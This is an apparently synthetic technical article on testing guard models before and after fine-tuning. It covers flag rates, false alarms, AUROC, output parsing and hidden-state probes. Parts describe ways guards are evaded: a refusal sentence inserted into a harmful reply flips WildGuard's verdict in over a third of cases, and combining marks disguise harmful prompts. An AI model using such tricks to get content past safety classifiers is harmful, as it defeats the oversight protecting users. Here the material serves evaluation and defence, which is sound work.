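# Refusal Rate and Latent Separation as a Before-and-After Test of Fine-Tuned Guard Models

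## Guard models, fine-tuning and what counts as degradation

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful. Operators run it alongside the chat model or agent that does the user's work. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, describes a common arrangement in which one guard checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it and another checks the reply before the user receives it. The guard does not answer the user's questions. When it flags a text, the surrounding software blocks the text or replaces it with a stock refusal.

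Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested such a filter by placing their guard, WildGuard, around Tulu-2, an open chat model with little resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. That system would therefore lose nearly all its protection if the guard stopped flagging.

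### How a guard gives its verdict

Meta's Llama Guard set a pattern that many later guards follow. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an input with four parts: a policy that lists numbered categories of violation, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI agent, the conversation itself, and the required form of the answer. The guard then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and training has narrowed that answer to a few fixed strings.

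According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 3 outputs only `safe` for an acceptable text. For a harmful one, it writes `unsafe` on the first line and lists the violated categories on the second, for example `S1,S2`, where S1 stands for violent crimes and S2 for non-violent ones. WildGuard reads a request and a reply together and writes three lines. In the model card's example on Hugging Face, a user asks how to rob a bank, the assistant declines, and WildGuard outputs `Harmful request: yes`, `Response refusal: yes`, `Harmful response: no`. The second line refers to the assistant's refusal. According to *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), the prompt for IBM's Granite Guardian contains a text and one risk definition, and ends with a question that the model must answer `Yes` if the risk is present or `No` if it is not.

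A printed verdict hides how close the call was. Before it writes a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software can read those probabilities directly. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, which Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reproduces, takes the "unsafe" score from the probability of the first token. Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of every variant of "Yes" among the twenty likeliest tokens, do the same for "No", and normalise:

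risk score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The operator then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the software flags every text that scores above it. The Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC noticed in *Tutorial* that Llama Guard 3 begins its output with two line breaks. A program that reads the first token therefore gets the probability of white space. Appending the line breaks to the prompt and reading the token after them fixes this.

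Newer guard models have succeeded these three but use similar formats. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested fourteen open guards, including Alibaba's Qwen Guard (4 billion parameters), NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety (8 billion), Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard (20 billion). IBM's line has reached version 4.1, which returns either a quick yes or no or a full reasoning trace, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

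### Flag rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

Two rates describe a guard's decisions. The flag rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the guard judges unsafe; machine-learning papers call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the guard judges unsafe. Qwen Guard's results on the 79,331 texts that Harsh and colleagues assembled, scaled down to about a thousand, look like this:

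| | Judged unsafe | Judged safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 460 | 88 | 548 |
| Harmless | 209 | 244 | 453 |

The flag rate is 460 out of 548, or 84%, and the false alarm rate is 209 out of 453, or 46%. The false alarm rate is high partly because of the labels. All the harmless texts came from one collection, where an automatic toxicity score of 0.5 or less counted as harmless. Roughly four-fifths of these texts scored above 0.3, so many were borderline.

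Qwen Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which the table counts as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe instead, the flag rate dropped to 47%, and their figures imply that the false alarm rate dropped to about 7%. The weights were the same in both cases. Moving the threshold on a numerical score has the same effect, so a flag rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

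AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the flag rate on harmful prompts is two out of three. If every score is halved, the AUROC stays the same because the order has not changed, but the flag rate at 0.5 falls to zero.

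Among real guards, too, the model that ranks texts better can catch fewer of the harmful ones. In the comparison by Padhi and colleagues, which pooled prompts and replies, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0 had a lower AUROC than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (0.782 against 0.826) but caught more of the harmful texts (75% against 61%). It also flagged more harmless texts, so its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, was lower (61% against 86%).

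### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's predictions with the target text and adjusts the weights to make that text slightly more likely. Guards are themselves fine-tuned models. WildGuard began as Mistral 7B, and Granite Guardian as IBM's general Granite 3.0 models. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α sets the size of the correction. In a square layer 4,096 wide, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA saves further memory by storing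 the frozen weights in 4 bits each. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), the main study of guards before and after fine-tuning, used QLoRA with rank 8 and α of 16 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

Training a small number of parameters can still change a model's behaviour substantially. The correction acts on every layer it is attached to, and its effect depends on the training examples.

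### Three kinds of training called domain adaptation

The simplest kind of fine-tuning uses labelled moderation examples from the domain. A hospital might have staff label messages from its own service as safe or unsafe, then train the guard on them. The target text is still a verdict, so the guard continues to train on its original task. Inan and colleagues did this with ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to perform about as well as its base model, Llama 2 7B, did with all of it. However, ToxicChat has its own definition of toxicity, so the experiment changed the policy somewhat as well as the domain.

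Other teams deliberately train on a changed policy. The games platform Roblox has 25 categories of violation, including soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms, which a general-purpose guard doesn't need to flag. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a guard with that policy in mind in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. To show why policies differ, they give the example of talk about dating, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for children. Some of a guard's verdicts should change after this kind of training.

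General instruction data, by contrast, contains no verdicts. Hossain and colleagues trained their guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. This is better read as a stress test than as the realistic domain adaptation they say it simulates, because the guard practises answering requests and nothing in the training rewards it for still writing "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who wanted a better guard for a clinic would have little reason to train it this way, although it could happen where a team tunes every model in a pipeline on the same domain text.

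Some operators can skip retraining because many guards accept a new policy in the prompt. Meta tells developers, including in the Llama Guard 4 edition of its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, that they can rewrite the category descriptions for their own use. IBM lets users bring their own criteria to Granite Guardian and also offers LoRA adapters for narrower tasks. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard whose policy is a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, such as whether a text promotes violence.

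How well this works depends on the guard. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) tested several guards on custom policies, including bans on financial and tax advice, and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. WildGuard scored 0.832 on standard safety benchmarks but only 0.688 on the custom policies, where a Llama 3.1 8B chat model with no guard training scored 0.788. After the researchers trained that Llama model on WildGuard's data, it scored 0.845 on the custom policies. The data alone therefore cannot explain WildGuard's poor performance on them, and its base model or fixed prompt format may matter more.

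### What counts as degradation

Safety degradation means that a guard model detects harm less well after fine-tuning, under the same policy. The fine-tuned guard, tested with the same labels, either ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones less reliably or flags fewer harmful prompts at the same false alarm rate. A drop in the flag rate alone does not establish degradation, because it has at least three other possible causes.

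An intended change of policy can look like degradation. Llama Guard 3's category S6 prohibits specialised medical advice, along with financial and legal advice. A hospital would probably remove that rule, and a guard fine-tuned to match would then pass texts about dosage that were labelled harmful under the old policy. It would score worse against those labels despite following the hospital's policy. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow such changes by deleting the violated categories from the prompt in some training examples and changing the correct answer to "safe". A fair test would use prompts relabelled under the new policy, or cover only harms that both policies prohibit, such as help with building weapons.

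A shifted threshold is another cause. Fine-tuning can lower all of a guard's scores without changing their order, as in the halved scores above. The guard then misses harmful prompts at its old threshold, which is dangerous if nobody notices, but an operator can fix this by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't repair a guard that has begun to score harmful and harmless prompts alike.

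The guard may also lose its output format, and then the measured flag rate depends on how the surrounding software handles text it cannot parse. The wrapper on Mozilla.ai's *llama guard* documentation page passes any text unless the guard's output contains the word "unsafe", so a guard that wrote gibberish would appear to flag nothing. The wrapper on the *wild guard* page blocks text when it cannot find a required verdict, so the same output would produce a flag rate of 100%. Neither rate would measure how well the guard detects unsafe text. When Inan and colleagues tried Llama 2 7B as a guard without any training, it produced only malformed output, and they recorded its score as zero.

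Token probabilities can provide a score when a guard doesn't write a verdict, but they can also hide that failure. Padhi and colleagues' formula divides P(Yes) by the sum of P(Yes) and P(No), so a guard that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.002 and "No" 0.001 still receives a risk score of 0.67, even though it would almost certainly write something else. A tester should therefore record the sum as well as the ratio. A guard that no longer writes verdicts is unfit for use whatever its score, but it may still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. Testers investigate this using hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token.

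### The before-and-after design

To attribute a difference to fine-tuning, the tester runs the original and fine-tuned guards under identical conditions, so that only the weights differ. Both receive the same prompts with the same labels, in the same template and with the same policy wording. The same program parses their verdicts and applies the same rule to any it can't parse.

Decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text, has to match too. Padhi and colleagues ran their guards at temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token. Sreedhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and averaged four runs. Either method is workable if used throughout, but mixing them is not, because, as LuisVasquezBSC points out, a guard that gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% will sometimes write "safe" when its output is sampled.

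A guard tuned with QLoRA is trained on top of 4-bit weights, so comparing it with a 16-bit original would mix the effects of compression with those of training. Because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, the tester can avoid this by loading the model once and running the prompts first with the adapter switched off, then with it on.

The tester compares the two guards' flag rates at two thresholds. The first comparison uses the old threshold and shows the effect of swapping in the new guard and changing nothing else. The tester then adjusts the new guard's threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts until its false alarm rate matches the original's, and compares the flag rates again. If the loss disappears, it came from a shift in the threshold. Detection has become worse if the loss remains and the guard still writes readable verdicts under the same policy.

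## What a refusal rate means for a guard model

A chat model's refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts it declines to help with, for example by answering "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when a user asks how to rob a bank. A guard model isn't expected to help users, so its equivalent of a refusal is an unsafe verdict, and its flag rate is how often it gives one. Hossain and colleagues call their measure for guards a refusal rate, which can mislead because the usual methods of scoring refusals suit chat models and can give badly wrong results on guards.

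### Three ways to score the output

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, lists the common ways to detect a chatbot's refusal: searching the reply for phrases from a fixed list, running a classifier trained on refusals, or asking a general language model to judge. For a guard model, a parser (a short program that reads the verdict) can replace the classifier.

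A phrase list contains expressions such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". Llama Guard's correct output for the bank robbery is `unsafe` on one line and `S1` on the next, which matches nothing on the list, so the scorer records no refusal. Adding "unsafe" to the list fixes this for Llama Guard but not for Granite Guardian, whose unsafe verdict is `Yes`. A scorer built for chat models could even count that as compliance. Hossain and colleagues scored their guards by keywords and labelled any output that matched neither refusal nor compliance "ambiguous". By that method, LlamaGuard refused only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, a figure that probably reflects the scorer more than the guard.

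A parser compares the first non-empty line of the output with the verdicts that the guard's format allows, and counts anything else as invalid. It has to match the whole line because "unsafe" contains "safe". It can store the category code separately. A guard that marks a fraud request `unsafe` and `S1` has flagged the request correctly but under the wrong category, which matters only to an operator who treats the categories differently.

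A tester who scores a guard's label probabilities instead of its text has to read them at the position where the verdict begins. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, scored Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard this way. They first read one guard's probabilities at the line breaks before its verdict, and got a flag rate of zero even though that guard flags almost everything. They now check in every run that the two label probabilities add up to nearly 1.

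When a judge model scores a guard model's output, the result depends on what the judge is asked. A judge asked whether the output is harmful will find nothing harmful, whether the guard wrote `unsafe` and `S1` or `safe`. Hossain and colleagues used LlamaGuard to judge WildGuard and reported an attack success rate. If LlamaGuard looked only for harmful content in WildGuard's output, that rate measures how often WildGuard wrote something harmful, not how often it missed a harmful prompt.

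The table shows how each method would score four possible outputs when the prompt is harmful, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Guard's output | Phrase list | Parser | Judge asked if the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsafe`, then `S1` | no refusal | flagged | harmless |
| `safe` | no refusal | missed | harmless |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | refusal | invalid | harmless |
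| Instructions for the crime | no refusal | invalid | harmful |

Only the parser distinguishes the right verdict from the wrong one. A judge could too if its instructions explained the guard's format, but it would add its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judge models, found that one judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of them. A program that treats a declined rating as an unreadable answer will report a formatting problem that doesn't exist.

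The gap between two scorers can also change with training, so part of a measured before-and-after change could come from the scorer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often versions of Google's Gemma, a chat model, refused harmless prompts, using both a phrase list and Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 usually gave the lower rate for the fine-tuned versions, but for the base model it gave 3.2% and the phrase list gave 0.4%, probably because a base model doesn't decline in the stock phrases on the list.

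### Four guards that the flag rate misdescribes

The refusal rate can mislead even when the parser makes no mistakes. Suppose a tester runs a guard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. The original guard flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 5 of the harmless ones, and all its verdicts are readable. The counts in the next four tables are invented.

The first fine-tuned guard flags everything.

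| Invented counts | Judged unsafe | Judged safe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful, after | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, before | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless, after | 100 | 0 | 0 |

After fine-tuning, the guard no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and an operator would have to switch it off. Yet its flag rate has risen from 80% to 100%, which looks like an improvement if that is the only figure reported. Something close to this happens with real guards. In one set-up in *SelfGrader* (2026), a guard called QGuard flagged nearly all the harmless prompts.

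Milder cases are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful prompts by adding combining marks, the characters that put accents on letters, and WildGuard flagged 25 of 100. It also flagged 45 of 100 undisguised harmless prompts, so the 25 flags are not good evidence of partial detection.

In the second guard, every score has dropped but the order of the prompts is the same.

| Invented counts | Judged unsafe | Judged safe | Invalid |
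|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful, after, old threshold | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Harmful, after, lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmless, before | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless, after, old threshold | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Harmless, after, lower threshold | 5 | 95 | 0 |

The flag rate at the old threshold correctly shows a loss of protection, since 25 more harmful prompts get through, but it doesn't show how easy the loss is to repair. The fall in false alarms from 5 to 1 hints at an easy repair, because a shifted threshold moves both rates in the same direction. However, a damaged guard can produce the same two numbers, so the tester needs the scores to distinguish a shifted threshold from a damaged guard.

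A guard model can rank replies well but flag them poorly, as some existing guards show. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, rates a guard's ranking across all thresholds. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, Google's ShieldGemma 2B scored 91 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 scored 95. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, their F1 scores were 26 and 88. ShieldGemma ranked the replies nearly as well as Llama Guard 4, but 0.5 was a very poor threshold for it.

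The third guard has learned to chat. It answers most prompts, or declines them politely, and seldom writes a verdict.

| Invented counts | Judged unsafe | Judged safe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful, after | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Harmless, before | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless, after | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The guard model's flag rate is 10% if invalid outputs count as misses, 67% if the tester drops them (10 of the 15 readable verdicts are "unsafe"), and 95% if the software blocks whatever it cannot read. Published studies also vary in how they treat such outputs. Harsh and colleagues left error outputs out of their benchmark. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of chat models, counted non-responsive outputs as refusals in its main run and excluded them from a follow-up.

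How unreadable outputs are counted matters little when nearly every output is readable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined judge models whose verdicts were readable 94% of the time. Counting the rest as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by at most 6 percentage points, and by less than 2 for five of the seven models. When many outputs are unreadable, a score can become meaningless. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a small code-checking model that gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. It still did well on one ranking measure because that measure counted unreadable answers as ties.

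Invalid outputs therefore need a separate column for both harmful and harmless prompts. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which covers the classification of security threats, reports them this way and also sorts them by type. For a guard, useful types would be polite refusals, answers to the request, and everything else. A guard that replies to a request for malware with working code has become a hazard itself, and the label "ambiguous" would group that reply with a correct `unsafe`.

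The fourth guard has the same totals as before, with 80 harmful prompts flagged and 5 false alarms, but it has nearly stopped flagging one kind of harmful prompt.

| Invented counts | Violence | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Flagged before | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 80 |

The false alarm rate hasn't changed here either, so the loss is visible only in the breakdown by category. Two small guards in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues had similar totals despite a difference of this size within one category. DuoGuard caught 64% of the harmful texts and EthicalEye 60%, but on violent texts DuoGuard caught 84% and EthicalEye 19%. EthicalEye made up the difference on insults and swearing. Each category needs enough prompts, because with 25 a single prompt moves the rate by 4 points.

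### False alarms on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that look harmful

Even a low false alarm rate can block many harmless messages, because most traffic is harmless. If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, a guard with a flag rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% blocks 80 of the 100 harmful messages and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About six in seven of the messages it blocks are therefore harmless.

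Testers measure false alarms on ordinary prompts to see what most users will experience. They also use harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", to see whether the guard reacts to alarming words or to what the user wants. XSTest, a widely used set of this second kind, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). OR-Bench is another such set. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports how often several guards flagged harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, instructions from Alpaca, and real conversations from WildChat.

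| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

Alpaca is too easy to show differences between these guards. It would be an especially poor test after fine-tuning on Alpaca, because the guard may have trained on the test prompts. The guards also rank differently on the two sets of harmful-looking prompts. WildGuard has the lowest refusal rate on XSTest but nearly the highest on OR-Bench. The WildChat rates are high for everyday traffic, although a stricter policy might count some of those conversations as harmful.

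On PHTest, the source of the mosquito example, Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian flagged 72%. The 45% that Zhang and colleagues reported for WildGuard came from harmless prompts written to match the topics of harmful ones. WildGuard's false alarm rate thus ranges from under 1% to 45% depending on the prompts, so it means little unless the test set is named.

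The Granite Guardian result matters for before-and-after tests because Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a Granite Guardian of that size and measured its behaviour only on harmful prompts. If a guard initially flags most things that look dangerous, its flag rate can fall because it has become more discriminating, and a test that uses only harmful prompts cannot show this.

A low false alarm rate should also be reported with the flag rate. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the detectors GradSafe and JBShield flagged 3 and 1. The paper attributes this to the detectors' more permissive rules, and Llama Guard also stopped more of the attacks. Whether a guard is more likely to flag harmless text or miss harmful text can also change with the benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) found that the ShieldGemma guards were much more likely to flag harmless text than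 to miss harmful text. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2B missed 55% of the harmful texts and, by their counts, flagged about 26% of the harmless ones.

### Refusal phrases in the replies under test

A sentence of refusal in a harmful reply can also lead a guard that judges replies to call it harmless, which can distort the flag rate even when the parser and the labels are sound. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted one sentence of refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request," into replies that people had labelled harmful. The harmful content stayed the same, so the correct verdict was still harmful. They tried three such sentences on each reply and measured the share of all harmful replies for which at least one sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that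 contain no refusal, including "The capital of France is Paris."

They tested nine guards from six families. These are the results on the 282 harmful replies in WildGuard's test set, with the extra sentence at the start:

| Guard | Verdicts flipped by a refusal | Verdicts flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
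| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the original replies, so adding a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The effect on the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard was small, and for the two Nemotron guards, refusals had barely more effect than the control sentences. The refusal's position also matters. On a second test set, Aegis2, a refusal at the end of the reply flipped 59% of WildGuard's verdicts and 24% of Llama Guard 3 8B's. But the control sentences appeared only at the start, so some of that effect may come from adding any sentence at the end.

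WildGuard's training data are a likely explanation. They contain 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". A guard can therefore learn that an apology means a safe reply. GuardReasoner's data have nearly the same pattern, while the Nemotron guards were trained on data with more varied safe replies. The order of the results fits this explanation, but Feng and colleagues did not retrain a guard on rebalanced data to confirm it. They found that switching off a small set of attention heads and neurons in seven of the guards cut the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

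The shortcut scores well on test sets built like these training data. For example, a program could label every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful, without assessing harm. On WildGuard's training replies to harmful prompts, it would flag all 8,341 harmful replies and wrongly flag only 2,294 of the 12,945 harmless ones (18%).

A tester who wants to know whether fine-tuning damaged a reply guard should report results separately for harmful replies with and without refusal phrases. Otherwise the flag rate can fall because the guard has become more likely to treat an apology as a sign of harmlessness, or rise because it has become less likely to, even if it recognizes harmful content as well as before. The tester can also run the guard, before and after fine-tuning, on pairs of replies that differ only in an added refusal, with an added neutral sentence as the control. The test set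 should also include harmless replies that help the user, so that refusals don't make up nearly all of the harmless class. None of this applies to a test that uses only prompts.

### Why the flag rate still belongs in the test

Despite these faults, the flag rate measures what the guard does in use. The surrounding software acts on the guard's verdict, so a harmful prompt judged "safe" goes through even if the guard's hidden states clearly mark it as harmful. The flag rate also reflects every step from prompt to decision, including the template, the threshold and the parser, and a fault in any of them can leave users unprotected.

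An operator can also act on a refusal rate. A fall from 80% to 55% means that 25 more of every 100 harmful prompts like those in the test reach the main model. No measure of distance between hidden states translates so directly into consequences. Testers can use the rate to compare guards with different architectures, and they can calculate it for a guard available only through a provider's interface, without access to its hidden states.

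## How latent separation is measured

A language model represents each input token as a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token input produces 1,600 hidden states. To measure latent separation, a tester runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the guard, keeps one hidden state per prompt, and calculates how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread.

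### Which token

In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A state from the middle of a prompt doesn't reflect later tokens, so testers use states near the end. The content position is the last token of the text being judged. The answer position is the last input token before the model starts its verdict or reply. Template tokens sit between these two positions, and in Llama Guard they include the required form of the answer.

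If the template puts the policy after the text, the guard has not yet processed the policy at the content position, so a new policy in the prompt cannot change the hidden state there. For Llama Guard 3, the tester has to append the two line breaks that precede its verdict, as when measuring token probabilities.

In chat models, the two positions carry different information. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at each position and tested it on requests from new sources. At the answer position, the classifier flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. At the content position, it flagged 27–51% of the harmful requests and only 1–6% of the OR-Bench prompts. The answer position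 therefore seems to reflect the model's inclination to refuse, while the content position seems to reflect more of what the request asks for. A guard's answer position comes before a verdict instead of a reply, so the contrast may be different in guards.

Hossain and colleagues used the last token that was not padding (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long). They don't say whether they put the prompts into the guard's template first. If they did, that token is the answer position; otherwise it is the end of a bare prompt, a format the guard was not trained on.

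### Which layer

Hossain and colleagues measured four layers between 50% and 100% of the guard's depth and reported results for the last one. Cao and colleagues took the median over all layers between 50% and 95%, which makes the result less dependent on any one layer.

Some testers instead choose the layer where the classes are furthest apart, which can bias the comparison. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that when similarity scores between models are noisy, the highest of many scores tends to exceed their average, and by more as the number of layers grows. The same is true of separation scores. If the tester picks the layer where the original guard best separates the test prompts, part of that guard's score is luck, and the fine-tuned guard will probably score worse at that layer even if its underlying separation hasn't changed.

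Choosing the layer on separate prompts avoids this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) chose the layer this way eight times for Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The best layer ranged from 12 to 23, so it is not a stable property of the model.

### Four measures of separation

The simplest measure is the distance between the class means. The tester averages the hidden states of the harmful prompts to get μ_h, does the same for the harmless ones to get μ_b, and takes the length of the difference:

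distance = ‖μ_h − μ_b‖

If fine-tuning doubled every number in every hidden state, this distance would double too, although the classes would overlap exactly as much as before. The Fisher score corrects for this by dividing by the spread. Hossain and colleagues define it as

Fisher score = ‖μ_h − μ_b‖ / (σ_h + σ_b)

where σ_h and σ_b are the average distances of each class's hidden states from that class's mean.

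The other common measures, d' and AUROC, require a probe, which is a linear classifier that turns a hidden state h into a score, w·h + b. The vector w sets the direction along which the probe compares hidden states, and b sets the threshold. Cao and colleagues fitted their probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and evaluated them on 288 others of each kind. Probes must be evaluated on prompts that were not used to fit them, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 80 prompts perfectly, even if their labels are random.

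Once every prompt has a score, the tester can calculate

d' = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

The same scores also give the probe's AUROC. If the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d' of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a d' of 6 gives 0.99999, so a model could lose a third of its separation with almost no change in AUROC. Cao and colleagues therefore also report retention, the fine-tuned model's d' divided by the original's. (The Alignment Quality Index, another measure of separation, combines several scores of how well the hidden states cluster.)

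### Frozen and refit probes

After fine-tuning, the tester can reuse the probe fitted on the original model's hidden states (a frozen probe) or fit a new one on the fine-tuned model's hidden states (a refit probe). The frozen probe tests whether harmful and harmless prompts still differ in the same way as before. The refit probe tests whether any linear classifier can still tell them apart.

The preprocessing has to stay frozen too. Before fitting a probe, Cao and colleagues standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They used the original model's means and standard deviations for the fine-tuned models. Recomputing them would remove any shift common to all the prompts and could hide that an old threshold had failed.

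The two probes can give different results. In the chat models whose refusals weakened, the median share of the original separation retained at the answer position was 0.38 with the frozen probe and 0.67 with the refit probe. Part of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in how the models arranged the information, and refitting did not recover the rest. Neither probe shows whether a model uses the information.

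### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state is a single number. Harmful prompts have a mean of +2 and harmless ones a mean of −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags everything above 0. The table shows three changes that fine-tuning might make, assuming normal distributions. The last change needs a second axis, on which the two classes have the same mean before fine-tuning.

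| | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | d' | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.998 |
| Both classes shifted by −3 | 15.9% | under 0.1% | 4 | 0.998 |
| Both means halved | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0.921 |
| Difference turned onto the second axis, frozen probe | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference turned onto the second axis, refit probe | 97.7% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.998 |

After the shift, the harmful mean is −1 and the harmless mean is −5. The probe misses 84% of the harmful prompts, although the classes are as far apart as before. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original rates exactly, just as moving the threshold does for a guard whose scores have all dropped.

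Halving the means brings the classes closer together, to +1 and −1. The probe flags more harmful prompts than it did after the shift, but this loss is harder to repair because bringing false alarms back to 2.3% would require the tester to raise the threshold to +1, where the probe flags only half of the harmful prompts.

Chat models show versions of both problems. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmful examples, a frozen probe largely kept its ranking but its old threshold often failed. Cao and colleagues trained models on harmless data. In those whose refusals weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the answer position, although AUROC never fell below 0.981. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed in place. This narrowed the gap between the classes and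 carried some harmful requests across the threshold.

In the last two rows, harmful and harmless prompts differ as much as before, but along an axis that the frozen probe does not measure. The frozen probe therefore performs at chance, while the refit probe works as well as the original did.

Smaller turns reduce the frozen probe's separation much less. If the spread is the same in every direction, a turn by an angle θ multiplies that separation by cos θ. At 30 degrees, d' falls from 4 to about 3.5, and the probe still flags 96% of the harmful prompts.

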